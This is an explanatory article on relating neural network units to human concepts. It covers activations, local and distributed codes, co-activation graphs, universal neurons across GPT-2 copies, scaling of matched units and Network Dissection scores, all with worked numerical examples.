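# Relating the units of a neural network to human concepts

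## What units, activations and concepts are

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the order of the steps, and a training procedure sets the constants in them, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs on a large set of examples are right. Even if the trained network can sort photographs or write good English, nobody has assigned meanings to its internal variables, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers who relate units to concepts look for such meanings after training. They examine the internal variables, singly or in groups, to find which human concepts correspond to them. For example, one variable may be high whenever a photograph contains a dog, or a group of variables may together indicate that a verb is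 in the past tense.

Attempts to relate units to human concepts are about as old as the methods for training networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, traces these attempts from papers published in 1986 to the work of Zeiler and Fergus in 2014. Zeiler and Fergus found that early layers of an image network detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Studies in 2015 and 2016 then found single units in text networks that tracked quotation marks, line length or negation. Researchers did much of this early work by hand, one unit at a time.

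### Layers, units and activations

The units of a network stand in layers, and each layer works on the numbers that the layer before it put out. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result y is the unit's activation for that input. The function σ is never a straight line, because a stack of purely linear layers could compute nothing more than a single linear layer. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used an S-shaped function that keeps every activation between 0 and 1. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and no constant has an activation of 1.5 for the inputs 0.9 and 0.3. For the inputs 0.1 and 0.8,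 the sum is −0.6, so the activation is 0. Researchers also call a unit a neuron or a node, and in an image network a channel or a filter.

In a convolutional network, long the usual design for images, a unit is a small grid of weights that the network applies to the patch of the previous layer around each position. The unit's activation for a photograph is therefore a map with one number per position, which shows where the unit responds and how strongly. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, write this as a(x, p), the activation for image x at position p. They studied a network called VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, so one photograph yields 512 maps there. They found that unit 150 in that layer has a map with high values over airplanes, although the training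 labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar".

Calling a unit "active" involves two choices. The first is how to reduce its activation map to one number per photograph; Bau and colleagues used the highest value. The second is what threshold to use when deciding whether the unit is active at each position. They set a separate threshold for each unit, at the level that its activations exceed at only 1% of all positions in all images. Every unit is therefore "active" equally often, even one that responds only weakly to anything.

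Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token carries a long list of numbers, h, which the layers read and add to. A layer has an attention part, which moves information from token to token, and a feed-forward block, which treats each token by itself. As Barez and colleagues give it, the block computes

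Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

and adds the result to h. Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the incoming weights of one unit, so σ(W₁h + b₁) is a list with one activation per unit, and W₂ turns that list into an update of the right length. A unit in this block thus has one activation per token, and 200 of them for a text of 200 tokens. That the block treats tokens separately does not make the activations blind to context. Attention has by then mixed information from other tokens into h, which is how a unit can respond to "bank" in a sentence about rivers and not in one about loans.

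The function σ acts on each feed-forward unit separately, so each unit is a distinct part of the calculation. The individual numbers in the running list h are not distinct in this way, because one could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. This makes feed-forward units a more sensible place to search for concepts than the single numbers in h, though it does not guarantee that a given unit represents one.

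### Concepts as sets of examples

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct and reusable piece of information that one can identify across instances or contexts. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes what concepts do without defining what they are. On his account, a concept separates the things it applies to from those it does not, and it enables whoever has it to perform certain tasks. For example, a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it.

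A researcher cannot correlate an activation with a definition, so they represent the concept with a set of labelled data. The kind of label has to suit the kind of activation. For "dog", the labels can mark which photographs contain a dog, which suits an activation that is one number per image. They can also mark the pixels that belong to a dog in each photograph, which suits a unit's activation map because the two can be overlaid. Bau and colleagues used labelled regions for 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. A second network, trained to outline objects, predicted these regions for the test images, so any error in its outlines affects the comparison. For text, the labels apply to words or whole sentences. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey covering both vision and language, mentions parts of speech, sentiment,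 tense and sentence length.

A set of examples is less specific than a concept, because the same examples can fit several concepts. Freiesleben describes a collection of images in which basketballs happen to be the only orange objects. Anything associated with "basketball" in that collection is equally associated with "orange", so no computation on those images can separate the two. Separating them requires different images, such as pictures of oranges and pumpkins without basketballs.

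The labels also limit what anyone can find. Barez and colleagues expressly allow for concepts that have no natural description in human terms, and there is some evidence that networks rely on them. Freiesleben points to classifiers that mistake a panda for a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. This shows only that the network depends on something people ignore, which could be useless for recognizing new images. But he also cites a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who concluded that some of these patterns do predict the right answer on new images. For example, a fine texture could reliably indicate a sweater even though people don't use it to recognize one. Freiesleben suggests that useful concepts of this sort outnumber the human ones, though he says this is speculation. Methods that compare units with labels can't test it, because they use "concept" only for properties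 that people can name and mark in data. A unit that matches none of 1,825 labels may carry nothing of interest, or it may follow a regularity that nobody thought to label.

### One unit per concept, or a pattern over several

How would a network store a concept, if it had one? The simplest scheme gives each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. Four animals are enough to show the difference. Suppose that units are either on (1) or off (0):

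| Animal | Local code on units A, B, C, D | Distributed code on units E, F |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 |
| wolf | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| cat | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| lion | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 |

With four units, A is the dog unit, but with two units, no single unit stands for the dog. E is on for the dog and the wolf, and F is on for the dog and the cat, so both are on only for the dog. Ten on/off units can represent ten animals with one unit each, or over a thousand with one pattern each. A researcher who tests E against the label "dog" will find it on for every dog but also for every wolf, so E will get a middling score even though E and F together identify dogs exactly.

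Using fewer units can make patterns ambiguous. If a wolf and a cat appear together, E and F are both on, which is also the pattern for a dog. In the local code, B and C are both on, so there is no confusion. Hinton and colleagues discuss this kind of confusion and conclude that broadly tuned units work well only when few things are present at once.

Besides being economical, distributed coding helps a network generalise. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. The change in its weights also affects every similar pattern, so the network will tend to predict that gorillas like onions too. Distributed codes also tolerate damage. They trained a small network to link 20 written words to 20 arbitrary meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, each of which took part in many words. The trained network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit usually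 made several words slightly less reliable, whereas with one unit per word it would have wiped out a whole word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of another word.

Hinton let a network learn its own code and then looked at what it had learned, whereas in the examples above somebody chose the code or looked only at its effects. The network had to complete facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. For example, given "Colin" and "has aunt", it should name Colin's aunts. Each person had one input unit, a local code that didn't show which people were similar, and the information had to pass through a layer of only six units. After training the network on 100 of the 104 facts, Hinton examined the weights leading into the six. One unit separated the English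 from the Italians. Another coded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. Nobody had labelled people by generation or branch. No unit coded a person's sex, probably because every relationship word in the task already fixed the sex of the answer. The network got all four held-out facts right in one training run and three in the other, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

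Hinton proposed describing such a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, to avoid arguing over whether the network really understands what "old" means. The unit then divides people into two sets, and comparing it with a concept means comparing the people for whom it is active with the people to whom the concept applies.

His six units also show that "local" and "distributed" are relative terms, since the same code is distributed relative to Colin but nearly local relative to nationality. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* makes this point, using "distributed" for a many-to-many relation between, for instance, concepts and neurons. It compares calling a representation distributed to calling an object "moving", which means little unless one says relative to what. So a unit that cleanly follows one concept does not show that the network gives every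 concept a unit. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) described one neuron per concept and full distribution as the two extreme views of how brains store memories, so not everyone at the time thought the choice lay between those two schemes.

### Association, readability and use

Suppose a network sorts photographs by the kind of place they show, and U is one of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer. On a test set, U is active for 450 of the 500 photographs with dogs and 25 of the 500 without. People would call U a dog unit, which could mean any of three things.

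They might mean that U's activation is associated with the presence of dogs. The counts support that for these photographs, but they don't rule out that U responds to leashes or lawns, if most of the dogs in the set are on one. An association also doesn't show which causes the other. Bau and colleagues examined a network that generates pictures of kitchens from random numbers, and found a unit that is active where lamp shades appear. That unit is part of the calculation that draws the lamp shades, so it is active before there is a picture in which to detect them.

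They might mean that the concept is readable from the layer. To test this, a researcher records all 512 activations for each photograph and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to tell from them whether there is a dog. If the probe is right on 96% of new photographs, U alone would do nearly as well, since guessing "dog" whenever U is active is right for 925 of the 1,000 photographs. So a concept that is strongly associated with one unit is also readable from the layer. But a concept can be readable without such a unit. For example, one can read "dog" from units E and F in the table without error, though neither is a dog unit. If the researcher leaves U out, retrains the probe and still gets 96%, then the layer also holds the information outside U.

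Or they might mean that the network uses the concept, so that whether it answers "park" or "kennel" depends in part on whether there is a dog. Neither the counts nor the probe can establish this. If every weight leading out of U were zero, U would still correlate with dogs but would have no effect on any answer. And as Lee and colleagues note, a probe is trained separately from the network, so it may pick up a correlation that the network never uses. Evidence of use has to come from intervening on the network, for example by ablation, which means setting U to zero and observing the output. The result can still be ambiguous. If nothing changes, the network may not use information about dogs, or it may get the same information from other units, as the 1986 word network mostly did when it lost a unit. If "kennel" becomes less likely, U affects the answer, but perhaps because of the leashes rather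 than the dogs.

Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if it activates on instances of the concept and removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction. Barez and colleagues apply a similar standard to a unit that stands for "blue". Its activation must be high at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation must push the output towards or away from blue things.

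## Correlation between units

Before comparing units with concepts, a researcher can compare them with each other. This takes no labels, only a set of inputs and a record of every unit's activation for each of them. Two units co-activate if their activations rise and fall together over those inputs. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which for units i and j is

r = E[(aᵢ − μᵢ)(aⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

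Here a is an activation, E is the average over all inputs, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a unit's activations. The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying all of one unit's activations by ten does not change it.

Pearson's formula measures how close the relation comes to a straight line. If two units rise together along a curve, the Spearman or rank correlation describes them better. It replaces each activation by its rank among that unit's activations and then correlates the ranks. When there are no ties, this reduces to

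ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between the two ranks of one input. For example, suppose unit A has activations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 for five photographs, and unit B has 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order of the photographs is the same for both, so ρ is 1, whereas r is only 0.88. ReLU units complicate this a little because they output exactly 0 for many inputs. Those inputs then share an average rank, and one has to apply Pearson's formula to the ranks instead of using the shortcut.

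### Building a co-activation graph

A network with 4,000 units has about eight million pairs of units, too many to read as a list. In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) turned the correlations into a graph, as neuroscientists do with correlated activity in the brain. Their co-activation graph has a point for each unit and a line, called an edge, between units that correlate. The units of the last layer represent the output classes, and they are the only points that come with names.

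*Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis* (Horta, 2023) builds a graph whose edges are correlations between units. Horta and colleagues ran test images through a trained network and recorded one activation per unit for each image. For a convolutional unit, they averaged its activation map. This discards position, so two units that respond in opposite corners of an image can look perfectly co-active. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of units, regardless of layer, and kept only the edges above 0.3. They chose this threshold because many graph methods cannot handle negative edges and a higher threshold would have cut some classes off from the rest. They admit that the choice biases what they find.

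Two of the three graphs came from small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, with ten classes each. The third came from MobileNetV2, a deeper network that sorted the photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten kinds of animal and vehicle with 94.43% accuracy. Its graph has 4,012 units and 184,144 edges, connecting about 2% of the possible pairs.

The Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities, then divided the graph into groups of units with stronger edges inside the group than to the outside. It also returns a modularity score, which is higher the more the grouping stands out from a random graph. For CIFAR-10, it put all four vehicles in one community and split the animals into two: deer, dog and horse in one, and frog, bird and cat in the other. Ten runs gave the same result, with a modularity of 0.489. A setting that favours larger communities merged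 the two animal communities. Clothes also formed sensible groups, such as T-shirt, pullover, coat and shirt, but the digits did not form groups with any obvious meaning.

Horta repeated the CIFAR-10 analysis on a MobileNetV2 with random weights. Modularity fell to 0.22, and every community mixed animals with vehicles, so the original grouping depends on training. But the trained network may have learned to separate backgrounds rather than objects, since photographs of animals tend to have grass or trees behind them, and photographs of vehicles tend to have roads, sea or sky.

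The graph can also rank single units. Horta and colleagues used two measures of how central a unit is. Its degree D is the sum of the weights of its edges. Its PageRank, a measure that first ranked web pages, also counts how central its neighbours are:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ PR(j)/D(j)

Here A is the weight of an edge, N the number of units and d a constant. They removed units from the networks one at a time and measured the accuracy. Removing the units with the highest PageRank first greatly reduced accuracy in all three networks, while removing those with the lowest first had little effect until many were gone. Ranking units by degree instead worked for CIFAR-10, made no difference for digits and gave the opposite result for clothes. This contrast is odd because the two measures are closely related on an undirected graph, where PageRank is exactly proportional to degree if d is 1.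 The PageRank result may be right, but an explanation of why degree failed would make it more convincing.

In his thesis, Horta tested the edges to the output classes more directly. For each class, he took the units in the first fully connected layer that correlated most strongly with it, activated them by hand and checked the network's answer. With seven units per class, the clothes network gave the expected answer for all ten classes, and the digits network did so 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. So at least in these small networks, strong correlation with a class was a good guide to which units can produce that answer.

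Horta also asked whether the network tends to confuse classes that share many units. The similarity of two classes was the number of units with edges to both, divided by the number with an edge to either. If "sandal" had edges to 40 units and "sneaker" to 50, with 30 in common, the similarity would be 30/60, or 0.5. Over all pairs of classes, the rank correlation between this similarity and the number of confusions was 0.5042 for digits and 0.6625 for clothes. He suggests that the shared units might cause the mistakes. But the points for the classes are the network's own output scores, and a network that confuses coats with pullovers will often give both a high score. Any unit that correlates with one score will then tend to correlate with the other, whether or not it causes the confusion.

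### What a strong edge shows

An edge means that one unit's activation helps predict the other's on the inputs tested. The squared correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line prediction accounts for. A correlation of 0.72 therefore accounts for about half the variance, and a correlation of 0.3, the threshold for an edge in Horta's graphs, accounts for 9% of the variance in the ranks. Edges may change with the photographs used. For example, a dog unit and a leash unit will correlate much more if most of the dogs are on a leash.

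Nor does an edge show that one unit affects the other. In the networks described so far, two units in the same layer cannot affect each other at all, because neither receives the other's output. Any correlation between them has to come from what they both receive. Suppose units A and B correlate at 0.72, and that both also correlate with a third variable C, which could be another unit or the amount of grass in the photograph. The correlation is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. The partial correlation removes from A and B whatever a straight-line prediction from C accounts for, and correlates the remainders:

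r(A,B | C) = [r(A,B) − r(A,C) × r(B,C)] / √([1 − r(A,C)²] × [1 − r(B,C)²])

= (0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8) / √(0.19 × 0.36) = 0

The correlations of A and B with C account for the whole edge between them. If A and B had correlated at 0.85 instead, their partial correlation given C would be 0.50, and C would leave much of their correlation unexplained.

A partial correlation of zero between units A and B, controlling for unit C, doesn't show how the three are connected. C may drive both A and B, or A may drive C, which in turn drives B, and both cases can produce the same correlations. Controlling for the wrong variable can even create a correlation. If A and B are uncorrelated, have equal variance and add up to C, each correlates with C at 0.71, and the partial correlation between A and B is −1. This is a risk in a co-activation graph because the output classes come after all the other units and depend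 on many of them. To find out whether A affects B, a researcher has to change A and observe B.

### Matching units across networks

Two units in separate networks cannot affect each other, so a correlation between them has to come from their common inputs. If two networks start from different random weights and each ends up with a unit that responds to the same inputs, that unit is probably not an accident of one training run.

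In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached 58.6% to 58.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so units can't be matched across networks by position. The researchers instead correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another, and paired them in two ways. First, they matched each unit with its most correlated partner, even if several units shared that partner. Second, they used each partner only once and chose the pairs with the highest total correlation.

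In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some units had an almost exact counterpart and others had none. The two methods agreed for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for faces where another uses five, which leaves one unit without a partner. They support the general idea with further analyses, in which groups of units in different networks represented similar information even when the individual units did not correspond. They also repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

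Anthony Bau and others extended cross-model correlation to language in 2018, using networks trained to translate, and Dalvi and others used it again in 2019. The most thorough count for language came from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They recorded the activations of the feed-forward units in five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 100 million tokens. The copies were trained on the same data from different random starts. For each unit in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any unit in each of the other four.

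With tens of thousands of candidates, some match will look good by chance. To account for this, they also mixed the units of each layer at random, which roughly amounts to rotating the coordinate system, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. A unit's excess correlation is its highest correlation with a real unit minus its highest correlation with a mixture, averaged over the four copies. If networks shared the information in a layer but divided it into units arbitrarily, the excess would be about zero.

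Of the 98,304 units in the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 had an excess above 0.5, the threshold Gurnee and colleagues used to call a unit universal. They acknowledge that this threshold has no principled basis. The share of universal units was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another language model, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. These shares are low, given that networks with the same design and training data should be the easiest to match. They are consistent with earlier work that Gurnee and colleagues cite, including a 2018 study by Wang and others that found "very low similarity" between networks with different starting weights.

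The few universal units usually had low activations, with occasional very high values, as one would expect of a unit that responds to one specific thing. The activations of the other units were distributed more like a bell curve. Most of the universal units also had a clear interpretation. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, another in medical texts, and several responded to a particular letter of the alphabet.

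*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tested whether networks use universal units more than the rest by setting units to zero and measuring the change in the predicted probabilities of the next token. Zeroing the universal units changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. This result is surprisingly strong if the others make up anything like the 96% to 99% that Gurnee and colleagues found, and it needs confirmation from other groups. The paper also found that units that became universal during training mostly stayed universal, especially in the later layers.

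### Matched units in larger networks

These studies compared networks of the same design, whereas Dravid and others (2023) looked for units common to different kinds of image network and called these units Rosetta Neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to such units as networks grow. They used four families of language model (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), with roughly 100 million to 30 billion weights and about 40,000 to 2 million feed-forward units. For images, they matched networks that generate pictures with networks that analyse them, using networks of up to 5 billion weights.

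The language models read the same 10 million tokens of text. Because models split text into tokens differently, the researchers first cut the text at the boundaries that both models shared and averaged activations within each piece. They then computed the Pearson correlation of every unit in one model with every unit in the other. Two units counted as matched if each had its highest correlation with the other. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so it could produce many pairs of unrelated units, but two checks suggest that it did not. Untrained networks yielded few matches, and only about 20 to 100 matches remained when the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the same inputs.

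In trained networks the number of matched units grew as a power of the total number of units N:

matched units = c × N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by 60%. The fits have an R² of around 0.99, but each curve is based on only three to six model sizes. DINOv3, a recent image network, showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is an addition to its training that keeps its internal activations close to their earlier statistics. The counts for GPT-2 fit the pattern only in part. The medium model had a smaller share of universal units than the small one, but it also had fewer of them, 1,253 compared with about 1,500 (4.16% of the small model's roughly 37,000 units). The two studies define a match differently, so the growth in absolute numbers may depend on the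 definition, though two models are limited evidence.

Why would the share shrink? Dravid and colleagues assume that the data contain more useful features than a network has units, so that most units have to carry mixtures. They rank the features by usefulness and suppose that the usefulness of feature r falls off as r^−β, with β greater than 1. A feature's isolation s is the variance that it contributes to its best unit, divided by the variance from everything else in that unit. Making a feature cleaner is worth log(1 + s) times its usefulness, and the isolation of all features together can't exceed a budget proportional to N. The best way to spend the budget is then

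s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

Substituting this into the budget, r₀ grows as N^(1/β), and so does the number of features whose isolation exceeds any fixed threshold. An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a β between 2 and about 1.4. If β is 2, quadrupling the number of units doubles r₀, and the isolation of a feature at half the old r₀ rises from 3 to 15. Larger networks therefore isolate more features, and isolate them more cleanly, but the number of features that remain in mixtures also grows.

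Isolation also determines how well two networks match. If the mixtures in the two units are unrelated, each unit correlates with their common feature at √(s/(1 + s)), where s is the unit's isolation, and the two units correlate with each other at the product of those two correlations. As in the example of A, B and C above, isolations of 4.3 and 1.8 give correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the feature, and 0.72 between the units. The theory explains the pattern, but nobody has measured β independently of the counts it is meant to explain. The researchers' simulation doesn't provide an independent measurement, because they built the predicted isolations into the artificial networks.

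They also tested the theory's prediction that matched units should become more selective as networks grow, while the others should not. For language models, they measured selectivity by a unit's effect on the output instead of its activations for different classes, which the usual selectivity index uses. They compared the unit's outgoing weights with the direction for each token in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis of those similarities, which is near zero if they follow a bell curve and high if a few tokens stand out. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen-2.5, the average excess kurtosis rose with model size for matched units and stayed near zero for the rest.

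For images, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that activated a unit most had a single visual feature in common. It judged five sets of 100 matched units and five sets of 100 unmatched units at each size. The share of units with a single feature rose with size for the matched units and fell for the unmatched ones in all the image families tested this way. As a check on its judgments, GPT-5.4 also predicted which of ten new images would activate a unit, when half of them did. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The top 20 images don't show how a unit behaves at lower activations, and the share of single-feature units fell when GPT-5.4 saw more images, although the gap between the groups remained. The evidence is therefore stronger for the difference between matched and unmatched units than for any particular number of units with one meaning.

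Matched units in larger language models also responded more to specialised text, especially computer code and mathematics. The Pythia models all had the same training data, so the larger ones had not seen more code. To test how specific one such unit could be, Dravid and colleagues compared a matched unit in Pythia-6.9B whose strongest activations were on JavaScript with an unmatched unit from the same layer, chosen in the same way. They used each unit to select functions from a collection in six programming languages, then trained a version of GPT-2 further on each selection. In the table, F1 measures how well the selection recovers the JavaScript functions (1 is a perfect score). Lower perplexity means better prediction of new JavaScript.

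| Selection of training text | F1 | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched unit | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched unit | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched unit did almost as well as the labels. The unmatched unit had also looked like a JavaScript unit from its strongest activations, but it picked out a lot of PHP and other web code. The comparison covers only one unit of each kind, so it shows how specific a matched unit can be but not how specific matched units usually are.

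## Measuring how strongly a unit is associated with a concept

Comparing units can show that two networks learned a similar unit, but not what that unit responds to. To find that out, a researcher needs labelled examples and an association score, which measures how closely a unit's activations match the presence of a concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a score for image networks that many later studies have used. It measures how much the region where a unit is active overlaps with the region that people labelled as the concept.

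### From an activation map to a label

Network Dissection starts with a labelled dataset called Broden, which Bau and colleagues made by merging five earlier collections. It has 1,197 concepts of six types: objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept, but textures and scenes apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The number of images per concept varies from an average of 59,250 for colours to 38 for scenes.

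The researchers run every image through the trained network and record each unit's activation map. They then set each unit's activation threshold as in the 2020 study of VGG-16, but at the top 0.5% of its activations instead of the top 1%. Activation maps are much coarser than photographs, with 14 × 14 positions in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. The researchers therefore enlarge (upsample) each map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating the values between positions. The unit's active region M consists of the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.

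If L is the labelled region for a concept, the association score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The vertical bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over all images that have any label of the same type as the concept. Suppose a unit is active on 3,000 pixels, dogs cover 5,000 pixels, and 2,000 pixels are in both regions. The union is 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.33. The score falls if the unit is inactive on parts of dogs or active elsewhere.

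Bau and colleagues label each unit with its highest-scoring concept and call the unit a detector if that score is above 0.04. They rate a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is how many different concepts have at least one detector in the layer, so ten airplane detectors count once.

The activation threshold limits how high the score can be. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. A looser threshold raises this limit for concepts that cover large areas, so it should favour colours and textures. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found this when they varied the threshold in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study. One unit matched paintings at 0.5% and another matched horses, but both matched "brown" best at looser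 thresholds. Both of the horse unit's labels may be right if it responds weakly to anything brown and strongly to horses. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) allows for such cases by computing the IoU separately for different ranges of a unit's activations.

### Detectors by layer and architecture

Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for units in AlexNet, an early image network they had trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, the raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a word or phrase described most of those regions. The check covered only units for which raters had accepted a description written by a person. Zhou and colleagues later broke these units down by type of concept. The last two columns of the table give the share of labels that raters accepted.

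| Layer | Units | With an accepted description | Colour | Texture | Object | Network Dissection labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 71% | 91% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last. The automatic labels are also best in the last layer, where they fit 138 of 194 units (71%), though that is only 54% of the whole layer. The method and a person sometimes described the same unit differently, as when the method chose "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

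In 2020 Bau and colleagues found that the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 had the most object detectors in the network. Its units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. But in a network that generates pictures of kitchens, the number of matched objects and parts peaked in the middle layers. This makes sense because the generator outputs pixels, which a classifier takes as input.

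Among networks trained on the same images, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more unique detectors than training on ImageNet, perhaps because recognizing a scene requires recognizing several objects. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count favours large networks, and VGG-16 had the most unique detectors relative to its number of units. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

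More detectors do not necessarily mean a better network. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, but accuracy was 50.5% with it and about 50.0% without it. The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colours as input.

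### Rotating the axes

With 1,197 concepts to choose from, some concept might match almost any unit or mixture of units. Szegedy and others concluded in 2013 that single units in the upper layers were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of them. If so, labelling units one by one would be a poor way to describe a network.

Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They applied a random rotation Q, which replaces the activations with 256 mixtures of them. For two units and a rotation of 45 degrees, activations a and b become

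(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

The first mixture of a dog unit and a car unit is high for both dogs and cars. The rotation loses no information, and reversing it before the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the mixtures had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original units, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both. After they retrained the layers above the rotated activations, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation. So the mixtures were almost as useful to the network as the original units, although far fewer of them matched a concept.

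This is good evidence that the labels don't merely result from searching a long list, because the researchers searched the same list for the mixtures. Units probably match better than the mixtures because the function σ acts on each unit separately, which can lead training to favour the units' own axes. But the test compares units only with random mixtures, so a mixture chosen to fit "dog" might match dogs better than any single unit does.

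### Other scores for the same unit

Many datasets have labels only for whole images, so researchers also use scores that don't need outlines. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images contain dogs and that a unit is active on 60 images, 40 of them with dogs:

| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Unit inactive | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the active images that contain the concept, and recall is the share of the images with the concept on which the unit is active:

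precision = 40/60 = 0.67

recall = 40/50 = 0.80

Either can be perfect for a useless unit. A unit that is active on one dog and nothing else has a precision of 1, and a unit that is active on every image has a recall of 1. Overlap, the IoU applied to images instead of pixels, penalizes both kinds of error:

overlap = 40/(40 + 20 + 10) = 0.57

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73. It always ranks units in the same order as overlap, because F1 = 2 × overlap/(1 + overlap).

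Pearson's correlation also works here, with 1 for "active" or "dog" and 0 otherwise. The formula then reduces to

r = (40 × 930 − 20 × 10) / √(60 × 940 × 50 × 950) = 0.71

This binary correlation treats every image that activates the unit the same way. Correlating the labels with the original activations instead also takes into account how strongly the unit responds.

The ROC curve shows what happens as the threshold changes. It plots recall against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of images without dogs on which the unit is active. The area under the curve is the probability that a random image with a dog has a higher activation than a random image without one, counting ties as half. If the unit can only be on or off, the area is the average of recall and the share of dogless images on which the unit is inactive:

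area = (40/50 + 930/950)/2 = 0.89

Mutual information measures how much knowing whether the unit is active reduces the uncertainty about whether there is a dog. If u is the state of the unit and c the presence of the concept,

I = Σ p(u, c) log₂ [p(u, c) / (p(u) p(c))]

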